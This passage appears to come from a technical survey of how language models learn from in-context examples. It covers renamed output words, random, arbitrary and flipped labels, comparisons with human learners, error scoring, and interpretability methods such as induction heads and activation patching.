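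A *characteristic sample* is a set of examples sufficient to identify the rule. For this class, it consists of every string of up to k letters, paired with its output. With the letters a and b and k = 3, there are 15 such strings, including the empty one. The rule changes only one of them, bab, which becomes baa. The other pairs rule out other possible rules. For example, ab → ab shows that a single a before the b is not enough to change the b. The 15 pairs determine the output for strings of any length, provided the learner knows that only three letters matter. The prompts therefore state the class, k and the alphabet.

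The models had to write the shortest list of rules that reproduced the examples. Recall is the share of the true rules that a model found, and precision is the share of its rules that were true. Compatibility is stricter because it requires the list to reproduce every example in the prompt. The table gives results for ten functions per setting, each with four letters and three rules. The prompts contained twice as many examples as the characteristic sample.

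| Model | Rules found, k = 2 | All examples reproduced, k = 2 | Rules found, k = 4 | All examples reproduced, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 40% | 13% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 80% | 37% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 90% | 73% | 10% |

These failures count against the models, because the examples did determine the rules. The cause is less clear, because the models had to search a far longer prompt as well as find a more complex rule. Raising k from 2 to 4 increases the characteristic sample from 20 strings to 340.

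Compatibility fell almost to zero when Hua and colleagues put four or five times the minimum number of distinct examples in the prompt, but it fell much less when they only repeated the minimal set. They attribute the drop to the new data rather than the longer prompt. However, part of the drop may come from the way compatibility is scored. A list of special cases can reproduce all the short strings but fail on the longer ones, and repeating the short strings would not reveal that failure.

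The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer work supports the same conclusion. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026), the success rates of all seven models fell sharply as the number of rules they had to infer increased. The paper also notes that a longer sequence may only require applying known actions more times, so using longer sequences in a test does not necessarily make the inference harder.

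### How people do on made-up languages

A prompt can determine the answer in theory and still be too hard for anyone to solve, so human results are a useful comparison. Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, taught 30 people commands in a made-up language, to which they responded with rows of coloured circles. This resembles a test that replaces both the input and the output words. Four words stood for single colours, such as "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. Three others worked like "twice" and "after" in SCAN:

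| Word | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| fep | shows the colour before it three times | dax fep → red red red |
| blicket | puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it | wif blicket dax → green red green |
| kiki | joins the parts on either side in reverse order | dax kiki lug → blue red |

Participants saw two demonstrations of each of these words, and the demonstrations stayed on screen during the test. Lake and colleagues assigned words and colours at random for each person, and offered two unused colours so that nobody could find the answer by elimination.

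People answered 84.3 per cent of the questions about a single function correctly. They scored 76.0 per cent on combinations such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue green red green, and 72.5 per cent on commands longer than any they had studied. These figures exclude people who failed attention checks, and stages in which a participant did not master the study examples in time. Without exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0 per cent. Recurrent networks trained on the same examples never exceeded 2.5 per cent accuracy.

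Many of the mistakes were systematic. In 24.4 per cent of them, people translated word by word, giving one circle for each word, even for words such as "fep". In 23.3 per cent of the mistakes on commands with "kiki", they joined the parts without reversing them.

A second experiment used deliberately ambiguous questions, such as what "zup" means if "dax" is red. With only red and blue available, 18 of 22 people answered with a single blue circle. When no demonstration showed how to join words, 93.9 per cent of the answers kept the order of the command. When every available colour already had a name, people split evenly between giving a colour a second name and assuming that the new word meant something more complex.

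People therefore fill gaps with shared assumptions, and a prompt that most of them solve may still be ambiguous. In the SCAN-like prompt above, a preference for keeping the order would lead them to choose KEL for "jump" before any demonstration had determined the answer. A trial with people can show that a prompt is solvable, but the tester still has to search for a second mapping that fits the examples.

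Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published every participant's answers to a task of this kind, so testers can compare a model's mistakes with people's. People outperformed ChatGPT and GPT-4 at the time, according to Devitt's news release for New York University. That comparison is too old to show how current models would do.

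### Learning what a new word means

Renaming output words also requires a model to learn new vocabulary from the prompt. *MAGNIFICO* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2023) tested this skill by having models turn questions into SQL, a standard language for querying databases. It gave words in the questions new meanings but left SQL unchanged. In "List the names of all heavy courses", for example, "heavy" means "worth four credits", so the query needs the condition "credits = 4". It paired each new meaning with a plausible word, a string of random letters, and a word that suggests something contrary. The prompt either explained the meaning in one line or illustrated it with five examples.

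To separate learning the word from skill at SQL, Patel and colleagues also asked each question in plain words and calculated

relative performance = min(accuracy with the new word / accuracy with plain words, 1) × 100.

Applied to CoFe's three models, the same ratio gives 53, 48 and 54, so their relative losses were similar although their starting scores differed.

All the models did well when they had five examples of a plausible word. Relative performance decreased as a word's usual meaning got further from the new one, so the contrary words were hardest. On a subset of eight meanings explained in one line, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 91.5 with plausible words and 86.0 with random letters. Every model did worse when a question contained two new meanings, and all except GPT-3.5-Turbo and StarCoder, a model for writing code, almost never succeeded. With random letters, the models were worse at combining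 two meanings from separate examples than from descriptions. CoFe queries with fictional words usually combine more than two new words.

Some of the success with examples may be copying. In one printed prompt, "overpaid" means earning more than 30,000, and every example contains "salary > 30000", the same condition the correct query needs. The model only has to find the fragment that always appears with the word. A meaning such as "most frequent" is a better test, because the SQL for it changes with the question.

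### Changing the inputs and keeping the mapping

Accuracy can also fall when the output words stay the same and every demonstration is correct. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the inputs of demonstrations but kept the mapping. One task was to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, with 32 demonstrations in the prompt. The researchers changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say ...", updated the label from positive to negative, and left the queries unaltered. As a control, they replaced inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east".

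| Model | Original demonstrations | Three quarters altered | All altered | All neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.9 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 99.8 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100.0 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Llama-2 7B scored 96.4 per cent without any demonstrations, so adding the altered ones lowered its score. They also lowered it more than neutral facts did. Qiu and colleagues suggest that repeated negation makes the model treat reversal as part of the rule and apply it to ordinary sentences.

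Looking for a second mapping suggests why the last step hurt performance so much. If every demonstration is like "I can't say that this film is wonderful", they all fit the rule "give the label opposite to the adjective". The demonstrations then don't exclude that rule, although each prompt also told the model to do sentiment analysis. If a quarter of the demonstrations are unaltered, that quarter excludes it. The drop to 80.3 per cent is therefore better evidence against Llama-2 7B than the drop to 56.9.

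Results on altered queries partly support the researchers' explanation. Altering all the demonstrations raised Llama-2 7B's accuracy on these queries from 48.0 to 88.7 per cent, so it could interpret such sentences. But Gemma-4 2B's accuracy fell from 46.1 to 28.8 per cent, so matching the demonstrations to the queries does not always help.

In a test with arithmetic word problems, the researchers added irrelevant numbers to the demonstrations and left the solutions unchanged. On the harder problems, Llama-2 7B's score fell from 50.5 to 28.2 per cent, while the 13B version's stayed at about 56. Input changes like this and changes of output format are both useful controls for output-word replacement.

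### Scoring a wrong answer

Once the demonstrations determine the answer, the tester still has to identify what went wrong. Suppose the query is "A visitor in the pile rolled a resident", and the model answers correctly with ordinary words:

ROLL ( IN ( VISITOR , PILE ) , RESIDENT , NONE )

The tester then replaces ROLL with FLIM, IN with OB, VISITOR with DAK, PILE with WUP and RESIDENT with NEM. The correct answer is now

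FLIM ( OB ( DAK , WUP ) , NEM , NONE )

and the model writes

FLIM ( DAK , OB ( NEM , WUP ) , NONE )

which says that the resident, rather than the visitor, was in the pile. Four scores describe this answer:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if every token is right, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Structural accuracy | 1 if the brackets and commas are right without the words; here _ ( _ , _ ( _ , _ ) , _ ) should be _ ( _ ( _ , _ ) , _ , _ ) | 0 |
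| Word coverage | expected words that appear in the answer / all expected words, leaving out NONE | 5/5 |
| Agreement | 1 if renaming the model's original answer gives its new answer, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The model got all five words right but put the phrase in the wrong place, which is a structural error. Other mistakes produce different patterns. Suppose KIZ means "room" and one demonstration is "The goose rolled a baby in a room" → FLIM ( ZOT , OB ( PIB , KIZ ) , NONE ).

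| Wrong answer | Exact match | Structure | Word coverage | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIM ( DAK , OB ( NEM , WUP ) , NONE ) | 0 | 0 | 5/5 | structural |
| FLIM ( OB ( DAK , KIZ ) , NEM , NONE ) | 0 | 1 | 4/5 | lexicon: "room" for "pile" |
| FLIM ( ZOT , OB ( PIB , KIZ ) , NONE ) | 0 | 0 | 2/5 | copying a whole demonstration |
| ROLL ( IN ( VISITOR , PILE ) , RESIDENT , NONE ) | 0 | 1 | 0/5 | writing the query's words in capitals |

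Exact match gives all four answers the same score, so a fall in exact-match accuracy could come from any of these errors. Word coverage would give full marks to an answer that listed every word in the prompt, so the tester should also count unexpected words, as precision does in *InductionBench*.

Even these scores do not always separate copying from a structural error. The first answer has the same brackets as the sentence about the goose, so the model may have copied that arrangement and filled in the right words. To find out, the tester can replace that demonstration with one that has different brackets but teaches the same words and rules. If the mistake changes to match the new brackets, the model was probably copying.

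Checking whether the model's two answers agree shows which errors depend on the output words. If the model had also attached the phrase to the resident with ordinary words, its two answers would agree although both were wrong, and renaming would not have caused the error. The tester should therefore report agreement separately for queries that the model answered correctly with ordinary words. The tester can also compare two sets of fictional words. If the model's answers disagree as often between those two sets as between ordinary and fictional words, the disagreement is not specific to losing the familiar words.

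## Tests with random, arbitrary and flipped labels

Most published tests of output-word replacement use classification tasks, in which the whole output is one short label such as "positive". A single label reveals little about how a model combines words, but copying, task recognition and learning the mapping predict clearly different scores. Researchers change the labels in three main ways, shown here on a prompt of four film reviews:

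| Review | Original | Random | Arbitrary | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A funny, moving film | positive | negative | foo | negative |
| Two dull hours | negative | negative | bar | positive |
| I loved every scene | positive | positive | foo | negative |
| The plot makes no sense | negative | positive | bar | positive |

The query is "A wonderful cast". A coin toss decides each random label, so nothing links the labels to the reviews, although two of the four happen to be right here. Arbitrary labels keep the rule but use words unrelated to praise or complaint. Flipped labels also keep the rule, but use words in a way that contradicts their meaning. The renaming formula applies to arbitrary and flipped labels because both rename the original labels one-to-one, but it does not apply to random labels because they destroy the mapping.

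The next table shows the percentage of queries that three idealised strategies would get right if half the queries were praise. The true label counts as right in the test with random labels, while the label that follows the demonstrations counts as right in the tests with arbitrary and flipped labels.

| Strategy | Original | Random | Arbitrary | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the latest label | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
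| Recognise the task and rely on training | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Learn the mapping from the pairs alone | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

When the query is positive, a model that only recognises the task as sentiment analysis answers "positive" even if the labels in the examples are flipped. If the labels are replaced with "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative, it has to guess between them. A model that learns the mapping from the examples answers "negative" in the flipped test and "foo" in the other.

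Real models can mix these strategies, and a sensible learner would also use what it already knows. Suppose it initially considers the usual meaning of "positive" 1,000 times as likely as swapped labels, and expects one label in ten to be a mistake. Each flipped demonstration is then nine times as likely if the labels are swapped as if they are not (0.9 divided by 0.1). After three flipped demonstrations, the odds still favour the usual meaning by 1,000 to 729, but after four they favour the swap by 6,561 to 1,000. A model that learns from the demonstrations could therefore ignore a few flipped labels, but not a large number of them.

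### Random labels

The random-label experiment by Min and colleagues covered 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Its 12 "models" are six language models, each used in two ways. The direct method picks the most probable label given the query, and the channel method picks the label that makes the query most probable. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all these models by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

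Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels, the direct models scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the correct set. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they compared. They conclude that the demonstrations mainly show the model which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer, which is close to pure task recognition.

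The result is weaker evidence against learning than it first appears. Even with correct labels, several of the direct models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. Sixteen demonstrations may also be too few for a learner to conclude that the labels are random. Suppose the learner described above also considers this possibility, and initially thinks it 1,000 times less likely than the usual meaning. If half the labels are right, eight demonstrations multiply the odds of random labels against the usual meaning by about 60, and 16 multiply them by about 3,500. Such a learner would trust the usual meaning until it had seen almost all of Min and colleagues' demonstrations.

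Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, object that the averages hide large differences between tasks. They varied the share of correct labels in 17 datasets and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × percentage of correct labels.

The slope β₁ averaged 0.309, so going from all correct labels to half correct would lower the score by about 15 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest value on a hate speech dataset. On that dataset, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored up to 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. The slope was smallest on tasks where the model did only slightly better than guessing.

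Yoo and colleagues also measure how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

label effect = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without demonstrations).

If a model scores 50 per cent without demonstrations, 80 with correct labels and 70 with random ones, random labels lower the score by only ten points. But correctly labelled demonstrations had added 30 points, so the effect is 10/30, or a third of the gain.

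Copying could also produce the 80-point loss on hate speech, so the loss is not necessarily a sign of learning. Suppose nine posts in ten are harmless. A model that ignores the posts and always repeats the most common label in the prompt will score about 90 per cent when the labels are correct. If every label is wrong, the most common label becomes "hate" and the model scores about 10 per cent. Yoo and colleagues checked for this by using equal numbers of each label in the demonstrations for their imbalanced datasets. The average slope fell to 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, still above zero, so label frequency explains only part of the effect.

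Accuracy can also miss a change in the probabilities a model assigns to labels. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still gives the correct answer. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) therefore measured probabilities, and tested every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt. Random labels lowered Llama-2 70B's average log probability for the correct label on all nine tasks. The drop was 0.51 on film reviews, equivalent to multiplying the probability by 0.6, but only 0.04 on one paraphrase task. The drop grew as demonstrations were added, and larger models were affected more.

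The later experiments contradict the general claim that models ignore how inputs and labels are paired, but they don't show that Min and colleagues measured wrongly. Models do recognise familiar tasks from badly labelled examples, and with few demonstrations this can account for most of their accuracy.

### Arbitrary labels

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* compared correct, random and arbitrary labels on the same 16 datasets. The researchers used random labels to measure task recognition and arbitrary ones, mostly numbers, to measure task learning. They drew a new pairing of numbers and classes for every prompt because even a number can have associations, such as "0" with "negative".

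With random labels, accuracy stayed almost flat as models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters and as the prompt grew from 8 to 32 demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about ten points with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* found that, given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct ones. LLaMA-65B also improved steadily with more demonstrations but still scored lower than it did with correct labels.

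Among arbitrary labels, letters and numbers worked better in these experiments than symbols such as "@" and "#". Yoo and colleagues found that letters and numbers also worked better than random words, possibly because random words bring unrelated associations. All three kinds still beat random labels from the original set. A model that only recognised the task could not do this, because it could not know which letter stood for which class.

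In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on seven tasks, using "foo" and "bar" as labels and 16 demonstrations per class. Replacing the ordinary labels reduced large models' accuracy very little and small models' accuracy much more. On two of the harder tasks, smaller models of the code-davinci-002 family scored close to chance with the new labels, while code-davinci-002 itself scored above 80 per cent. It had lost about half of its correct answers when An and colleagues replaced the output words in CoFe, so a general inability to use unfamiliar output words cannot explain that loss.

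The label task is much easier, though, because a model that already distinguishes praise from complaint only has to learn which of the two is "foo". *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* acknowledges that a model may be linking the new labels to concepts it already has, which would be an advanced form of task recognition. Success with arbitrary labels shows that the model learned the names of the classes from the prompt, but not that it learned the distinction between them.

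To test whether a model can learn the distinction too, Kossen and colleagues built a dataset from private messages between two of the paper's authors. The model had to identify which of them wrote each message, and it could not have learned their private writing styles in training. All but one of the models tested beat guessing, and larger Llama-2 models did better than smaller ones. Wei and colleagues also report that large enough models can classify lists of numbers by a linear rule, with arbitrary labels. These tasks are better evidence that in-context learning can go beyond naming familiar classes.

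The two abilities may interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, measured both during training and found that they competed, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the competition caused the poor performance.

### Flipped labels

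Flipped labels are the hardest of the three designs because the model has to write the opposite of the label it would normally give. Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels on six two-class tasks but kept scoring the answers against the original labels. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and a model that follows the flip perfectly scores close to zero.

Text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with all labels flipped, so it gave the flipped answer 77.5 per cent of the time. The lowest accuracy among Google's PaLM models was 31 per cent. Smaller models stayed close to their original accuracy and often did not drop below 50 per cent. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a word's usual meaning emerges as models get larger.

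Scale explains only part of the result. The accuracy of GPT-3's largest model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50 per cent, so Wei and colleagues counted it as "small" along with the rest of its family. If whether a model follows flipped labels helps determine whether it counts as small, the conclusion that small models fail to follow them is partly circular. PaLM's largest model has 540 billion parameters, but OpenAI never published the size of text-davinci-002. The comparison within PaLM is cleaner because those models had the same training data and differed only in size.

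Instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made models better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at following flipped ones. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the tuned version of PaLM-8B beat the original by 9.6 points and almost matched the untuned PaLM-62B. With flipped labels, none of the tuned PaLM models fell clearly below 50 per cent. The tuning examples used ordinary labels, so they gave the models practice in using demonstrations but also reinforced the labels' usual meanings. Tuning doesn't always prevent a flip, since text-davinci-002 flipped its answers and belongs to a family that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), fine-tuning on arbitrary labels, called symbol tuning, restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

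Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models do not respond to flipped labels. The models they tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, learned to predict flipped labels better than chance on many tasks. But the models remained much less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations stopped helping before the prompt was full. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but later made no difference. When the labels were A and B, the models learned both ways of assigning them to the classes about equally easily, more slowly than the usual labels but faster than flipped ones.

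This plateau is harder to reconcile with learning than the slow start is. The learner in the example above becomes more certain with every flipped demonstration, but these models did not. Kossen and colleagues conclude that preferences from training have a lasting effect. However, the models' input limits capped the number of demonstrations, and models with longer limits might eventually have overcome those preferences.

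They also changed the rule partway through the prompt. In one version the labels went from normal to flipped, in another from flipped to normal, and in a third they alternated. Once a prompt contained equal numbers of both kinds, a learner that weighted all demonstrations equally would have given the same answers in all three versions. The models instead favoured the more recent rule. Copying the latest label would not explain this, since both labels appear under both rules. Favouring the recent rule could be a reasonable response to a rule that seems to have changed, but it means the order of the demonstrations can change what a model appears to have learned.

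### An override rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, makes the stronger claim that small models cannot learn flipped labels at all. The tests covered eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

The rate is zero by definition. Let y be the true label of a query and φ(y) the label after the flip. The paper counts an answer as an override only if

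answer = y and answer = φ(y).

Both conditions can hold only if y = φ(y), but the flip changes every label. If the true label is "positive", the flipped one is "negative", and no answer can be both. The tasks with three or four labels rotate them, so every label changes. Even a model that followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly would therefore have an override rate of zero.

The paper excludes answers that match neither label, so on a two-label task every remaining answer that does not match the true label must match the flipped one. The percentage of answers that followed the flipped labels is therefore 100 minus the published accuracy. The table gives this percentage for the film review dataset SST-2.

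| Model | Accuracy with eight correct labels | Followed the flip, one demonstration | Followed the flip, eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 21.5 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 13.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 23.9 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8 | 12.7 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 7.7 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 16.0 | 33.1 |
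| Gemma-3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 9.9 | 37.0 |

After flipped demonstrations, the base Llama model gave the flipped label in well over half of its answers. Its accuracy against the true labels fell from 91.9 per cent with correct demonstrations to 37.4 per cent with flipped ones, so it must have switched from the true label to the flipped one on at least 54.5 per cent of the queries. The renaming test checks for this kind of agreement. Most of the other models became less accurate without clearly adopting the new rule, and Gemma-3 4B hardly changed.

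The share was still rising steeply when the experiment stopped at eight demonstrations. For the base Llama model, it rose from 33.6 per cent with four demonstrations to 62.6 per cent with eight. Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations on two-class tasks. Krishna Kumar's prompts also told the model to classify the review as POS or NEG in the usual way, so a model that followed this instruction rather than the demonstrations would look as if it had failed to learn. The experiment shows that most small models resist a few flipped labels when the instruction conflicts with them, but it does not show that they are unable to flip their labels.

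Krishna Kumar also calls the answers incoherent because they fit neither the true meanings nor the demonstrated ones. That can't happen on the two-label tasks, where every counted answer fits one or the other, but it can with more labels. On news topics, 43.9 per cent of the tuned Llama-3.1 model's answers fit the true meanings, 20.8 per cent followed the rotation, and 35.3 per cent did neither. Rotating four labels is therefore a useful addition to a two-label flip, because it distinguishes a model that follows the new rule from one that just follows the old rule less often.

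### Models without attention, and newer models

All of these experiments used transformers, whose attention heads can attend to any earlier label. State-space models such as Mamba have no attention and instead process text one token at a time, compressing it into a running summary of fixed size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

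On 16 classification datasets, all seven models did worse as the share of correct labels fell, contrary to what Min and colleagues had found. When only a quarter of the labels or none were correct, adding demonstrations made the results worse. In the flipped-label test, Wang, Tse and Zhu applied the same one-to-one change to the labels in the demonstrations and to the expected answers. The demonstrations helped all seven models, and the models with attention improved most as more demonstrations were added.

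The researchers take this as evidence that all the models can learn new associations from a prompt, but the gains alone do not establish that. A model that follows the labels' usual meanings gets fewer flipped answers right than it would by guessing. If flipped demonstrations only weaken this tendency, its score rises towards chance without it learning a new rule. This could explain why Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2, which gained almost nothing from correctly labelled demonstrations, did gain from flipped ones. A model's score on the flipped answers has to exceed both chance and its own starting point to show that it has learned the flip.

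There appears to be no published flipped-label test of the strongest models of late 2026. The closest recent results suggest that flipped labels are still difficult for the models tested. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped labels for financial news, but needed far more demonstrations than it did to take on a persona. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task where the model must say whether a series of steps leads back to the start. With "yes" and "no" swapped, prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning did much better.

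Models that also process images can overcome some strong expectations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 on images that contradict what the models learned in training. In the counting task, the models gave many correct answers a probability near zero without demonstrations, and 16 demonstrations raised it substantially. The probability of correct answers on ordinary images hardly changed. This task requires the model to rely on the image over its expectations, but not to use words in a new sense, because the numbers keep their normal meaning.

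A single answer can also reflect both the demonstrations and the meanings of the label words. Gao and Gao tested models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using a concept's own words as labels, and traced part of the models' preference between the labels to the demonstrations and part to the words' meanings.

### Identical labels and nonsense labels

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, argues that models stick to the labels they see in a prompt. In the main task, a model reads a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations carried the label "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered at most 12 per cent of the dog queries correctly. With equal numbers of both labels, they scored 51 to 86 per cent. Pythia-1B scored zero with eight "cat" demonstrations and still scored zero with 16.

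A model that learned the mapping could give the same answers. The rule "always answer cat" fits all eight demonstrations and is simpler than any rule about animals. If the demonstrations describe only cats, the ordinary rule fits too, and the prompt doesn't determine the answer. If some describe dogs, only the constant rule fits, and a model that scores 0 per cent has done the demonstrated task perfectly. Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for a constant rule, so the collapse doesn't show whether the model learned the mapping or copied the label.

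Replacing the last "cat" demonstration with a correctly labelled one raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent, while putting the correct one first had no effect. A learner that ignored order would have done equally well on both prompts. But Liu scored only dog queries, and a model that copied the most recent label, "dog", would get all of them right. Adding cat queries would show whether the model was distinguishing cats from dogs or just copying a different word.

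Liu's main evidence comes from a test with meaningless labels. Liu gave each of the eight demonstrations one of the words "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", shuffled so that they followed no rule. Four models gave these five words 42 to 67 per cent of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Liu argues that a learner should treat such labels as uninformative and return to "dog", and that the result must therefore come from retrieving words rather than from inference.

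The labels don't show which word goes with which animal, but they do show what kind of word to expect. In all eight cases a short nonsense word follows the description, never the name of an animal, so a learner that found no rule should expect another nonsense word. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, can roughly predict how often that word will be new. It sets the chance of a new word equal to the share of observations made up of words seen exactly once. Three of Liu's words appear twice and two appear once, so the chance of a new word is 2/8, which leaves 75 per cent for the five words already seen. The models gave those five words less than 75 per cent. Their answers are consistent with copying, but also with a sensible guess by a learner that has found no mapping.

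In an experiment with four animals, Liu used only "cat", "bird" and "fish" as labels in the demonstrations and left out "dog". The experiment gives some evidence that a model does not treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of possible answers.

| Model | Probability of "dog", all four labels shown | Probability of "dog", never shown | Dog queries correct, "dog" never shown |
|---|---|---|---|
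| Pythia-1B | 32.7% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.3% | 34.5% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.0% | 40.9% | 46% |

Leaving "dog" out of the demonstrations made all three models less likely to answer with it, as Liu predicts. But Llama and Qwen still answered "dog" almost half the time, and they could not have copied it from a label. They apparently identified the task as naming the animal from the other three labels, and supplied the missing name from what they had learned in training. Pythia almost never supplied the missing name, and its answers fit Liu's account much better.

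Identical or shuffled labels are therefore poor tests of whether a model can learn a mapping, because the prompt contains no mapping to learn. A better test of fixation would keep a real rule in the prompt, with both labels equally common and queries from both classes, and change only the order of the demonstrations. The correct answers would then stay the same, so a model that had learned the mapping should not shift systematically towards the most recent label.

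## Looking inside the model for copying and for rules

Copying and applying the mapping require different information inside the model, even when they give the same answer. To answer "bar" because earlier complaints had that label, a model needs a record of which class of sentence each label followed. If researchers find that record and change it without changing the prompt, the answer should change when the model applies the mapping but not when it only copies the latest label.

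### Induction heads

The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how it works together with a second head in an earlier layer. Take the sequence "red cup tin map red":

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "cup" now also records that "red" came just before.
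2. At the second "red", the induction head attends to the position with that record.
3. It copies the token it finds there, so "cup" becomes more likely to come next.

Olsson and colleagues call a head an induction head if it does this matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Matching and copying can work with any tokens, so an ideal induction head would copy a renamed output as readily as the original, but only when the query repeats an input from the examples.

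When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. But they measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is much broader than performing a task from demonstrations. For large models, their evidence is mostly correlational.

They also found that a head can copy random text and still do something more abstract. In one test, each line named a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a number that depended on the combination of categories. "July bird" and "April fish" were both 0, while "gray bird" would be 2. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories as the current one. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current line but had a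 different number. This head also met the definition of an induction head, so finding an induction head is not enough to tell whether the model matches words or categories.

The attention pattern alone is not conclusive either. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalised models during training for showing the typical induction pattern. Some of them still learned to repeat random sequences, and one did so by reading the information from neighbouring positions.

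Real models also fall short of the ideal procedure. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia models on patterns of random tokens. The models could follow patterns they were unlikely to have seen in training, but they did worse when the tokens were rare. So when a model is less accurate with fictional words, some of the loss may come from the copying step, even if the model has the mapping right.

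### Activation patching and ablation

Researchers test what a part of a model contributes by changing its output and observing the answer. In activation patching, they take the new values from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the output of one component with the saved value. If the model now favours "Paris" over "Rome", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that only encodes that the sentence is in English, or that the answer is a city, has no effect because both prompts share those features.

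Patching a value from a working run into a broken one tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer, and the reverse tests whether the component is necessary. The results can differ. Breaking one head may change nothing if another head does the same job, and restoring one head may change nothing if it has to work together with another.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. It can understate how much a head matters, because other heads sometimes take over when one stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

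Both methods need controls. Removing any group of heads may damage a model, so *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares removing induction heads with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting a prompt to create the second one can lead to different conclusions about the same model. A checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore includes repeating the analysis with other corruptions, measures and random seeds.

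### How a model finds the right label to copy

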